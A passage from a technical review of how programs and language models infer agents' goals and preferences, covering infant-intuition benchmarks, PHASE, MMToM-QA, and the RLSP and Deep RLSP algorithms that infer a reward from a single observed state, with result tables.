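
### Later programs on the same benchmark

Researchers soon improved on the first networks. The table shows the percentage of problems that four programs got right, with 50% expected from guessing.

| Test | Original video network (2021) | Video transformer (2023) | IRENE (2023) | Bayesian model (2022) |
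|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multiple agents | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Detour after the wall has gone | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficient or inefficient agent | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Key needed or not needed | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) used a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of a video to relate to each other. It was the first neural network to do well on the preference test, and it worked from the video frames alone. But it sometimes confused one agent with another. When a new agent appeared, the network's predicted frames showed the old agent instead in 28% of cases.

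The video transformer also did well on the instrumental test overall, scoring 85%, but apparently for the wrong reasons. In its predictions, the key often vanished at the first step, before the agent had touched it, and the barrier often vanished at the end even if nobody had used the key. In the training videos, the key was always next to the agent, and the barrier was always gone by the time the agent reached the object. The network seems to have learned this timing without learning that the key removes the barrier.

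Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, gave their program, IRENE, the type, position and colour of each shape in every frame, so it didn't have to work out from the picture which shape was the agent. IRENE was much better than earlier networks at distinguishing efficient from inefficient agents, but its score on the preference test was no better than guessing.

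This failure is odd, because IRENE did fairly well on the test with multiple agents, which also involves preferences. The earlier videos in each test may explain the difference. In the preference test, the preferred object is always in roughly the same place, so the agent could just as well be choosing the place. In the test with multiple agents, the objects move around, and the agent follows its preferred object. The three-month-olds who watched an actor reach for objects also learned more from varied actions than from repeated ones.

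*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents the Bayesian model. It uses inverse planning, but it also learns from one video to the next how likely each agent is to choose each object and how efficiently the agent moves (the β of the noisy-rationality formula).

Suppose the model starts by treating every strength of preference between a blue and a red object as equally likely, and then sees an agent choose blue eight times out of eight. It now gives blue a probability of 9/10 for the next choice. The model measures surprise by how far the ninth video moves its probabilities:

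| Ninth video | Probability of red before | Probability of red after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent goes to red | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A new agent goes to red | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same agent goes to red because walls surround blue | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model has already removed blue from the list because the agent cannot reach it. The same few assumptions therefore give the right order of surprise in three of the tests. The model also measures how much its estimate of the agent's efficiency changes and how improbable the agent's movements are. It turns each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so one very surprising feature makes the whole video implausible.

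Bortoletto and colleagues left this model out of their comparison because it was scored differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the weights of their three measures on artificial problems similar to the test problems, instead of using the largest prediction error. The model also received the exact position of everything on the grid, and its designers had built in the ideas the benchmark is meant to test, such as stable preferences and unreachable goals. Its near-perfect score shows that these ideas are enough to solve the problems, but not that a program could learn them from video.

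### AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a similar benchmark with three-dimensional scenes that include ramps, gaps, doors and bridges. It has four types of problem. One concerns preferences and another concerns efficient action. The third copies the experiment in which ten-month-olds saw an agent cross some obstacles and refuse others, and the program has to infer which object the agent values more. In the fourth, an agent jumps behind a screen, which then falls to reveal either an obstacle that explains the jump or something that makes it unnecessary.

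Shu and colleagues tried to anticipate shortcuts that a program might learn. It might predict a jump whenever a wall appears, so some videos have a wall that is out of the way or has a doorway in it. It might ignore walls and predict the straightest path, so in other videos the agent passes through a solid wall, which ought to be surprising. Or it might learn that the surprising result is always an empty space behind the screen, so in some surprising videos the screen hides a wall that is too low to explain the agent's jump.

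Adults rated the surprising videos as more surprising on average, which confirms that the problems match human expectations. The researchers compared a neural network with an inverse planning program that included a physics simulator. The network was reasonably accurate when the test problems resembled its training problems, but much less accurate with new arrangements or types of problem. The inverse planning program performed better on both.

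### How much of the video these tests require

Hein and Diepold's video transformer did almost as well on the preference test with one earlier video as with eight. One can be enough because the score only depends on which ending is more surprising. After a single choice of blue, the Bayesian model in the example above would give blue a probability of 2/3, which is far from certain but already makes going to red more surprising than going to blue.

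The network may not have needed all of that one video either. Hein and Diepold removed small pieces of it one at a time to find which one affected the prediction most. In 53% of cases, that piece came from the last two frames, when the agent had reached its object.

A program could in principle pass the preference test with two still images, one from the end of an earlier video and one from the end of the ninth, each showing the agent beside an object. If the objects differ, the ninth video's ending is surprising. The program would need information that the agent had stopped beside each object and wasn't just passing it. It would also have to assume, as infants seem to, that agents pursue objects rather than places.

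The last frame is not enough for the test of efficient action, because the agent is beside the same object in both endings. The program needs footage of the route, or at least a frame from the middle of the detour. The same is true of the jump behind the screen in AGENT.

In the AGENT problems about value, the last frames of the four earlier videos would show two obstacles that the agent had crossed and two that it had not. But a picture of an agent in front of a wall looks the same whether the agent has given up or has not started, so a program given only the pictures would also need the information that the agent had finished.

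### PHASE and SIMPLE

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* tests goal inference directly with PHASE, a set of 500 animations in which two figures can push circles towards coloured squares, go to the squares themselves, or help or hinder each other. The figures differ in size and strength and can't see the whole scene. With 36 possible goals, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

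The designers could check whether people's answers were correct because they had assigned the goals themselves. This was impossible with the imaginary walkers who dropped crumbs. On the 100 test videos, participants chose the right goal 78% of the time on average, and were right 89% of the time about whether the figures were friendly, neutral or adversarial.

In another experiment, people controlled the figures to achieve goals the researchers had assigned, and other people watched the full recordings. The viewers' most common answer matched the assigned goal in 96.5% of cases, compared with 97% for similar PHASE videos. A group's most common answer can be right much more often than a typical member's, so individual viewers may have been less accurate. The viewers also chose from a list of goals, and the players had no reason to hide what they were doing, which probably made the goals easier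 to identify.

SIMPLE, the program in the same paper, searches for a combination of goals, relationship and physical strengths that would reproduce the video. Strength matters because a figure that stays beside a circle without moving it may have no wish to move it or may be too weak. The program works in four steps:

1. It makes 15 initial guesses, each covering both figures.
2. It simulates what the figures would do under each guess, using a planner for their decisions and a physics engine for their movements.
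3. It looks for a short stretch of video where the simulation goes wrong, and uses that stretch to propose a better guess.
4. It decides whether to replace the old guess, with better matches more likely to be accepted, and repeats the process for six rounds.

The probability of the video under a guess is proportional to exp(−βD), where D is the total distance between the simulated and observed positions. The researchers set β to 0.05. If D is 20 units larger for one guess than for another, the video is about 2.7 times less probable under the first.

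SIMPLE was more accurate overall than the other programs. In three of the four types of scene, its accuracy on goals did not differ significantly from people's. The exception was competition, as when both figures want the same circle in different places. SIMPLE was right 59% of the time in these scenes and people 76%, though the estimate for SIMPLE is imprecise (95% confidence interval 41% to 77%). The probabilities SIMPLE gave to the goals correlated at 0.82 with the distribution of people's answers, compared with less than 0.6 for each of the other programs.

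One of these was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a *vision-language model*, which takes images or video together with text and answers in words. It received the videos and instructions listing all 36 goals. Another, SocialGNN, was a neural network trained on PHASE videos. SocialGNN classified no competing pair as adversarial, and often classified the two figures as cooperating. Two figures pulling a circle in different directions stay close together and move with it, much like two figures carrying it.

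A third program used inverse planning without physics, tracking only simple facts such as whether a figure was touching a circle. When the two figures had unrelated goals, the program was good at recognising that their relationship was neutral but identified their goals only 35% of the time.

SIMPLE had several advantages in this comparison. It received the exact positions of everything in the scene, while Gemini had to extract them from the video. Its simulator could also produce animations of the same kind as the test videos. Although the paper describes SIMPLE as needing no training, its initial estimates of strength come from a small network trained on PHASE. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

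The final frame alone would probably be enough to identify some of the goals, for example when a circle has ended up on a square. SIMPLE's initial guesses favour goals that a figure has reached or moved closer to, so they depend mainly on positions at the start and end of a stretch of video. But a still of two figures holding the same circle could show cooperation or a tug of war. Even the video can be ambiguous while the figures are in contact, and how each one moved before they met is often the best evidence of what it wanted.

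### Household scenes in video and words

MMToM-QA, a benchmark from 2024, has 600 questions about what a person at home believes or is trying to find. The original problems combine video and text. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses written accounts of what happens instead, and investigates why language models made mistakes.

They suspected that models were losing track of events. In their method, a language model converts the story into a description of the starting state and a list of actions. An ordinary program then carries out the actions, skips any impossible ones, and records the state after each one. The language model answers the question from this record. The table compares these answers with those the model gives when it reads the story directly and reasons step by step.

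| Language model | Belief questions, story only | Belief questions, with record | Goal questions, story only | Goal questions, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70.6% | 80.3% | 42.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 91.0% | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 51.5% | 89.0% |

All three models did much better on questions about goals when they had the record. With it, GPT-4o scored 88.3% on the whole benchmark, compared with 82.5% for people. GPT-4o scored 77.4% when the story was converted into a list of actions but the resulting states were not checked. Yi and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mainly test whether a model can follow events.

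This conclusion may go a little too far. The record also includes which objects each person has seen and what each has heard, and deciding what someone has seen is part of working out what they believe. Still, a model that could not infer goals at all would not reach 89%, even with cleaner evidence.

Some of the remaining mistakes are real errors about goals. In one story, Karen opens a fridge and then a microwave, which contains crisps, but she does not take them. GPT-4o had a correct record of these actions but concluded that she was looking for crisps. A photograph of Karen at the open microwave would support that conclusion, but the sequence counts against it because she left the crisps after finding them. Of 40 wrong answers the researchers examined, 27 were reasoning errors like this one and 13 came from mistakes in the record.

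MuMa-ToM, a successor with 900 problems, involves several people who act and talk to each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 44.4% of its questions about social goals when given the story and 82.2% when given the record. People scored 93.5% on the whole benchmark.

Models had even more trouble following events in pictures. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* reports that when Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o described grid animations in words, their accounts were so often wrong or incomplete that a second program could not reason from them reliably. Asking the model what was in each square, one square at a time, gave usable results.

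The same paper controls for shortcuts in some of its puzzles by changing the instructions while keeping the pictures the same. In these puzzles, a figure collects coloured keys to reach a gem. Depending on the instructions, a key may open one door of its own colour, every door of that colour, or only a door of a different colour. A figure walking towards a red key may therefore want a different gem under each rule, and a program that has only learned to match colours will make mistakes when the rule changes. The paper's inverse planning program matched people's ratings better than the language models did, including OpenAI's o3, whose performance varied across the puzzles.

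The program also did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash answering directly from the same description of the scene. This seems to conflict with the results of Yi and colleagues, whose language models did well once they had an accurate record, but the tasks were different. Yi and colleagues asked the models to pick an answer from a list, while the key puzzles required ratings that matched how confident people were. A model can often pick the most likely goal and still estimate its probability poorly.

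### Single images

A model given a single image doesn't have to follow events, but it must guess what came before. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, asked four models open-ended questions about 30 images. GPT-4 did best, and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini came close. The models often struggled with complex situations such as bullying and cheating, where the visible action may be ordinary and what matters is why the person is doing it.

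Smaller models sometimes identified the right intention while relying on the wrong visual cues, which is possible because many situations have a usual explanation. A model that recognises a kitchen can predict that the person is making a meal, and will often be right without using what is in the person's hands. Such background knowledge is a legitimate part of goal inference, since it supplies the prior in Bayes' rule. But a correct answer based only on the prior does not show that the model can use the evidence in the image.

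*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger set of 5,095 questions about images of rituals, traditions and social occasions. The questions cover emotions, beliefs and social norms as well as intentions. The best of ten models released between 2023 and 2025 answered 93.9% correctly. Scores on questions about false beliefs ranged from 19% to 83%.

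The high overall score may partly reflect how the answers were worded. Al Nazi and colleagues suspect that models tend to choose answers that describe people positively, and that many of the wrong answers were negative. If a picture shows a wedding guest smiling at the bride, a model could choose "She is happy for her friend" over "She resents her friend" without using the picture. Asking the same questions without the images would show how many answers depend on them.

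Even without this shortcut, the score would measure agreement with the people and the language model that prepared the questions, because a photograph of a ceremony rarely comes with a record of what the guests were thinking.

Pairs of nearly identical examples can also reveal shortcuts. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (2025) uses such pairs for questions about the physical world, because superficial visual or verbal cues can inflate scores on video tests. Suppose the two examples in a pair have opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the difference between them will give the same answer twice and get no credit. One that guesses at random between the two answers will get credit a quarter of the time.

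The same method would suit single images of people pursuing goals. In one of the puzzles that Chandra and colleagues showed to adults, a figure holds a pink key and stands next to a green one. Removing the pink key changes what the figure could do next, and so may change its most likely goal, but leaves almost everything else in the picture the same. A model that answered both versions correctly would have to be taking the pink key into account.

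## Algorithms that infer a reward function from one state

Most programs in the benchmarks above choose from a short list of goals. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) instead tries to infer a whole reward function from a single snapshot. Shah and colleagues published it in 2019 and tested it in small grid worlds. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended it to simulated robots as Deep RLSP.

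Both algorithms start from the observation that people who have lived in a home for a while have already arranged it to suit them. Suppose Alice asks her new robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is still whole after all the times she has crossed the room, so the robot can infer that she wants it kept that way. Jeon and colleagues give a similar example, in which a paved path and a carpet lead to the same place. If the carpet has no footprints, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

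The method can only detect preferences that would have left a visible difference. A hard-wearing carpet looks the same whether Alice enjoys walking on it, dislikes it or never thinks about it.

### How RLSP works

The algorithm needs to know the observed state, what every action does in the environment, and the number of steps, T, for which Alice has been acting. It also needs a list of *features*, which are the aspects of a state that might matter to her, such as the number of broken vases. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

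R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

The designer chooses the features f, and the algorithm looks for the weights θ. A negative weight on broken vases means Alice dislikes them.

The first step is to work out how probable the observed state would be if Alice had a given set of weights. The algorithm assumes that she is noisily rational and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to what the robot sees:

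P(observed state | θ) = Σ P(start) × P(path | start, θ)

The sum runs over every path of T steps that ends in the observed state. This is close to the snapshot formula for the corridor with two boxes, but it doesn't divide by the length of the path, because every path has the same length and the snapshot always comes at the end.

Next, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the observed state more probable. If the environment involves no chance, each possible past calls for this change to a feature's weight:

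change = amount of the feature in this past − amount expected from the same start under the current weights

The algorithm averages these changes over all possible pasts, counting the more probable ones more heavily. Then it repeats the process with the new weights.

Suppose Alice took a single step, and could equally easily have gone through the vase or round it. The weight on broken vases starts at 0, so the model gives her a 50% chance of breaking the vase. In every past that fits the snapshot, she didn't break it, so the weight changes by 0 − 0.5, to −0.5. With β at 1, the model now gives her a 38% chance of breaking the vase, so the weight falls by another 0.38. It would keep falling forever, because a stronger dislike always makes an intact vase slightly more probable. RLSP prevents this with a prior that favours weights near zero. With a normal prior whose standard deviation is 1,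 the weight in this example settles at about −0.4, which is only a mild dislike because one step reveals little about Alice's preferences.

Realistic cases have too many possible pasts to list. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 10⁷⁰ ways to act for 100 steps, so RLSP uses *dynamic programming*. It moves forward through time and stores, for each state, the combined probability of all the paths that reach it and their combined effect on the weights. This is fast if the environment has few enough states to list.

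The last step is to combine the inferred reward with the task. On its own, the inferred reward tends to rate the observed state very highly, because Alice supposedly worked towards it. A robot that starts there and is free to do nothing would probably do nothing. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a 2020 dissertation, calls this a "status quo bias". RLSP therefore adds the two sets of weights:

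final weights = inferred weights + λ × weights for the stated task

If λ is too small, the robot stays where it is, and if λ is too large, it walks through the vase. Shah and colleagues adjusted the equivalent setting for every method they compared. They also tried building the stated task into the prior, with similar results. They do not regard either approach as a real solution, because Alice is asking the robot to change a state she arranged herself, so her request is likely to conflict with the preferences the state suggests.

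### Tests in five grid worlds

The researchers compared RLSP with a robot that followed only the stated task and with two that were also penalized for changing things. One was penalized for any change in the features. The other's penalty, *relative reachability*, applied when the robot made states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The table shows how the robots performed when RLSP knew where Alice had started.

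| Environment | Stated task only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A toy train runs round a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples lie in a basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| The train needs a battery, and the task mentions the train | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
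| The train needs a battery, but the task does not mention it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase stands far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

A simple penalty for changed features can go wrong, as the toy train example shows. The train's position is a feature that changes at every step, so the robot with this penalty immediately broke the train, which kept it in one place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, because the train moves regardless of what Alice wants.

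In the apple environment, the robot received no task. Alice's basket had been empty and now held two apples. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot picked more. Neither penalty could produce this behaviour, since a penalty only discourages a robot from changing things.

The battery environment is the clearest case of a change that Alice would welcome. The train stops unless someone gives it a new battery within ten steps. In the snapshot, the train was running and one of the two spare batteries was gone. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries. The second conclusion is probably wrong, but keeping the train running uses up batteries, so the snapshot hardly distinguishes the two goals. The robot delivered the battery anyway, but the mistake could have mattered if someone had offered it a free box of batteries.

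These successes show little more than that the approach is possible. The researchers designed the environments to suit the question and chose a short list of features that included the right ones. Relative reachability used no such list, although it did use a model of how the environment worked.

### An unknown starting point

In the last environment, Alice walked from the bottom left corner to a black door. The vase was far from her route but on the robot's route to the purple door. RLSP was given her starting position, and no sensible path from there went through the vase. The intact vase therefore provided almost no evidence about her preferences, and the robot broke it.

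When the researchers specified only that Alice could have started anywhere, RLSP's robot avoided the vase. One possible start was the purple door, from which the shortest way to the black door runs through the vase. If Alice had started there and didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it. Suppose an Alice who didn't care would break the vase from one in five of the possible starts. The vase would then survive 80% of the time if she didn't care and nearly always if she did, so an intact vase is about 1.25 times as likely if she cares. This evidence is weak, but it is enough to make the robot avoid the vase when walking around it is easy.

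The robot's protection of the vase was partly luck. Alice had never had a reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence of what she wanted. The same reasoning would lead the robot to protect an ugly vase that she would gladly lose. When Lindner and colleagues reused this environment two years later, they treated learning nothing about the vase as the correct result.

Not knowing the starting state made less difference in the other environments. RLSP inferred a weaker dislike of broken vases in the first room, because in many of the pasts it now considered, Alice had no chance to break one. It also stopped inferring that she liked carpets. It had made that mistake when it knew her starting point, because the few routes from there usually crossed a carpet. It inferred a weaker wish for apples, since one or both might have been in the basket from the beginning. The robot still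 behaved correctly in all these cases.

### How long the past lasted

The assumed length of the past, T, affects different preferences in opposite ways. An unbroken vase is stronger evidence of care after a longer time, so RLSP protects the vase at least as well when T is too long as when T is correct.

In the apple example, the evidence is how many apples she has collected in the time available. Suppose it takes five steps to pick an apple and carry it to the basket. Two apples is the most anyone could collect in ten steps. In 100 steps she could have collected 20, so having only two suggests that she wasn't very interested. If she had ten steps but the algorithm assumes 100, it will fail to infer that she wants apples.

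In the battery environment, the robot performed worse when it assumed Alice had been acting for 100 steps. The snapshot would then make sense only if she had waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, and hardly any reward function would lead her to do that.

If RLSP assumes too short a past, the one or two actions that fit in it could serve many purposes. This leaves the purpose uncertain, so the robot mostly does what the stated task requires.

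Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP degrades gracefully, because with a wrong T the robot did no worse than if it had followed the stated task alone. Chandra and colleagues, whose backward-tracing algorithm appeared earlier, call it "highly sensitive" to T. Both descriptions fit the results, since a wrong T rarely makes the robot destructive but can easily keep it from inferring what Alice would like it to do. A real home may have no single right value of T, because the vase may have stood there for ten years while somebody picked the apples this morning.

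Chandra and colleagues avoid the problem by considering pasts of every length. They also drop the assumption that the snapshot comes at the end of the agent's activity. RLSP needs that assumption, which is often false. A robot that makes it and arrives while Alice is painting the living room might infer that she likes her furniture under dust sheets. But their method picks one goal from a list, so it does not replace RLSP when the aim is to infer a whole reward function.

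### Simulating backwards with learned models

RLSP needs a list of every possible state, so it cannot handle a robot whose joints can take any angle. Deep RLSP instead samples possible pasts, working backwards from the observed state.

It first trains two neural networks on recordings of the robot, most of them of random movements. One compresses each state into 30 numbers, which serve as the features. The other learns to guess the previous state from the current state and the last action. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

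1. It trains a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that does well under the current estimate of the reward.
2. It trains an inverse policy, which guesses what action led to a given state.
3. It simulates backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along the way.
4. It simulates forwards from the point where each of these pasts begins, using the ordinary policy, and adds up the features again.
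5. It raises the weights of features that were more common in the backward simulations and lowers the weights of those that were more common in the forward ones.

Suppose the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken. The backward simulations start from an intact vase, so it stays intact throughout, but in the forward simulations the policy breaks it. The algorithm therefore lowers the reward for a broken vase. It stops changing the weights once the two kinds of simulation agree.

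The simulated pasts start at one step and grow to ten. Lindner and colleagues also tried 30 steps, but small errors in the backward model accumulated and the results were worse.

Unlike RLSP, Deep RLSP doesn't use information about the likely starting state, because its inverse models learn from a mixture of recordings. This information can matter. If Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, a good guess about her flight depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo. The advantage of Deep RLSP is that the assumed length of the past matters much less. It still requires knowledge of how the world works, because it uses a simulator to run the forward steps.

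With hand-chosen features, it reproduced the desired behaviour in every grid world where RLSP had succeeded.

### Returns from 1, 10 and 50 states

Lindner and colleagues ran a harder test with three simulated bodies: a pole that has to stay upright, a two-legged "half-cheetah" that runs, and a one-legged hopper. They trained an expert for each task using the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP 1, 10 or 50 random states from the expert's performance, without the reward.

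They also tested two simpler methods. The first ignores the past and rewards the robot for states whose features resemble those of the observed states. The second, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy until another network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL normally learns from whole demonstrations, but here it received single transitions (a state, an action and the next state), which is still more than the other methods had.

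The table shows the average score over three runs. Each group of three numbers is for 1, 10 and 50 states (or transitions).

| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Staying similar | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
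| Hopping, where a fall ends the trial | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
| Hopping, where a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

Given a single state, Deep RLSP learned to run in both directions, scoring roughly a third to two fifths as high as the expert. GAIL mastered only the pole task. GAIL's higher scores in the first hopping test are misleading because its hopper stood still or toppled slowly, while Deep RLSP's hopped and fell over.

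But staying similar to the observed state, without simulating the past, worked much better for running backwards. Given one state, this method scored 12,443, compared with 5,730 for Deep RLSP and 13,361 for the expert. It also had a higher average than Deep RLSP in both hopping tests that used one state. This surprised Lindner and colleagues, who conclude that a single state specifies running very well.

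The reason is probably that these states include the speeds of the body and its joints as well as their positions. A state from the middle of a backward run includes the cheetah's fast backward motion, so a robot can only stay similar to it by running backwards. One state therefore contains more information than a still image, which has no speeds and which someone could match by holding the runner's pose.

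The method of staying similar to the observed state failed completely at balancing the pole, probably because of how it measures similarity. It multiplies each feature of the new state by the same feature of the observed state and adds up the results, so a state can score higher by having more of a feature than the original. Rewarding extra speed is fine for a runner, but balancing a pole requires keeping it near one exact position.

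Deep RLSP averaged 303 on the pole task, but with a standard error of 299 across three runs, nearly all the points must have come from one run. That run balanced the pole most of the time, and the other two failed almost at once. This was also the only task in which the training recordings included an expert, because a pole that moves at random falls before the networks can learn what balancing looks like.

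More states did not reliably help. In the second hopping test, the score rose from 1,850 to 2,998 with ten states and fell to 1,667 with fifty. With so few runs, some of this variation is probably due to chance.

### Balancing on one leg and jumping

Simulating the past was more useful for behaviour that is harder to describe. The researchers used two skills a half-cheetah had discovered by itself: balancing on its front leg while edging forwards, and moving in big leaps. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance in much the same way, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. The policies trained to stay similar looked nothing like either skill.

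Leaping was harder. One state produced erratic hops, ten produced slightly bigger jumps, and only fifty produced a fairly close match. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the balancing state is more informative because its low speeds rule out a somersault. A cheetah in mid-air at high speed could be partway through many different movements.

No true reward exists for these skills, so the researchers judged them by watching videos. They also tried to measure the resemblance with another neural network, but the results were inconclusive. Training a new policy thoroughly on the inferred reward made things worse, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The inferred reward was good enough to guide a short period of learning, but it did not accurately describe what made the skill good.

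AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) compares learning from a single state with an earlier method that needed a person to make 750 comparisons between video clips to teach the cheetah to run. Using a single state saves that work if the world already contains the right state. In these experiments, that state existed only because the researchers had first trained an expert on the true reward.

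### States that do not show what people want

Lindner and colleagues point out that Bob's room may be a mess because he is too busy to clean it, even if he minds the mess. If tidying would take him an hour, a robot can conclude from the mess only that he values a tidy room less than that hour. He would give up much less by using the robot's time, so he might be delighted to have it tidy the room. To infer this, the robot would have to know how else Bob could have spent the hour, which it can't learn from the room.

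Alice may also have been bad at getting what she wanted. RLSP allows for occasional mistakes, but not for someone who is still learning to cook and has burnt every pan. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from 2026, analyses people who improve as they go. It proves that some methods can recover their preferences under certain assumptions, and that no guarantee is possible under others. However, its observer watches the person act over time, whereas a snapshot would not show whether the burnt pans were early attempts or recent ones.

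Other good conditions exist without anyone having worked for them. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, so RLSP would find no effort from which to infer the preference. It could even infer the opposite of what people want. Human activity has added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, so an algorithm that treated every human effect as intended might conclude that people want more of it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

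The opposite mistake is to credit people with something that happened by itself. A robot that doesn't know that hard water leaves limescale might find a kettle coated in it and infer that the owner likes it that way. RLSP avoids such errors in the grid worlds because it has a perfect description of how those worlds work. Shah and colleagues note that a robot could not learn such a description from one state and would have to explore first.

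Both algorithms assume that one person produced the state, but several people usually share a home. Suppose one flatmate likes the living room at 17 degrees and another at 21, and they have settled on 19. An algorithm looking for a single set of preferences would infer a preference for 19 degrees, which neither of them has. Lindner and colleagues expect shared spaces to need new algorithms, because each person's behaviour is limited by what the others do.

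Some inferences could also be easier if, as Shah and colleagues suggest, the environment is treated as the work of several people with different tasks but common rules. If one person has been cooking, another exercising and a third looking for lost keys, and the vase is still intact, then keeping it intact is probably a rule they all follow. The robot could then adopt the rules without taking up anyone's task. This would also help in the apple example, where Alice doesn't want the robot to start harvesting apples when she has asked for something else.

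### A reward for changing nothing

Any snapshot fits a reward function that gives reward only for the exact state shown. A robot can earn that reward by keeping every cup and cushion where it is. Lindner and colleagues expected a neural network that learned its own features to arrive at a similar reward function, because one state does not contain enough information to show which features matter.

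Both algorithms exclude it by fixing the features in advance, so their results depend heavily on which features the designers choose. In the first grid world, the method of staying similar broke the vase because the relevant feature counted broken vases. That count was zero in the observed state, so the method gave the feature no weight. It would probably have kept the vase safe if the designers had counted unbroken vases instead, even though the two counts describe the same facts about the room.

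Even with good features, a robot that infers a reward from one state mostly learns what to leave alone. Shah argues that this is where the inference is most useful, because people tend to forget to mention those things. The dissertation recommends that the robot treat what it infers from the state as a starting point and revise it as it interacts with the person. If the request and the state conflict, the robot could ask. For example, if the vase is in the only path to the purple door, the robot would do better to check with Alice than to rely on a preset value of λ.

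### Work since 2021

The figures for Deep RLSP date from 2021. Its main weakness was its learned models: Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train, and they expected general progress in learning models to improve the algorithm directly. Researchers have since adopted parts of the idea more often than all of it. The algorithm by Chandra and colleagues is the closest successor, but they designed it to predict human judgements about goals and did not use it to control a robot.

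Penalties on change have developed separately. *Attainable utility preservation* generalises relative reachability by penalising actions that greatly change how well the robot could pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this by replacing the penalty's fixed strength with one that adjusts during use, with a guarantee on how often the system breaks its limits. In the easier battery task, the robots' success depended on a penalty strength set by hand. Automatic adjustment addresses the difficulty of choosing that strength, but does not by itself distinguish a used battery from a broken vase.

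Some recent benchmarks for language-model agents pose a similar problem in software. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), an agent receives a request in a simulated world of devices and applications, and it can inspect their current settings. Hidden rules determine what its actions do, and it can fail by doing something it should have known to avoid. Unlike RLSP, the agent can try actions and observe their effects.

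*WordInferBench* (2026) tests whether agents can infer how to edit a Word document from the document itself. Its 165 tasks involve paragraphs, lists, tables, tables of contents, hyperlinks and diagrams in files from the web. A document is a good example of an environment that someone has shaped. If all its tables have captions above them, an author who asks for another table probably wants its caption above it too, but is unlikely to say so.

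## Systems that learn a person's preferences from a few observations

RLSP learns what Alice wants from one home and a description of how that home works. A robot can learn more from a single tidy shelf if it also knows how other people arrange shelves, what else the owner could have done, or how the owner answers a question. This knowledge matters most when the robot has few observations. But a robot that relies on what it knows about other people can mistake an unusual person for a typical one.

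### Using other people's arrangements

Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, asked 75 people to arrange a dining table, an office desk and some coloured shapes in a simulator, which took each person about five minutes. They trained a program, NeatNet, on 67 of these people and tested it on the other eight.

NeatNet compresses a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the arrangement from the list. The list is too short to record every position, so the program has to find facts about the person that affect many objects at once. Left-handed and right-handed table settings formed separate clusters when the researchers limited the list to two numbers.

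In one test, the researchers hid an object from a person's table and asked the program where it belonged. These are the average errors in centimetres:

| Object | NeatNet | NeatNet without the person's numbers | Average position among other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 5.7 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Fork | 1.2 | 15.0 | 15.1 |
| Knife | 1.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| Plate | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

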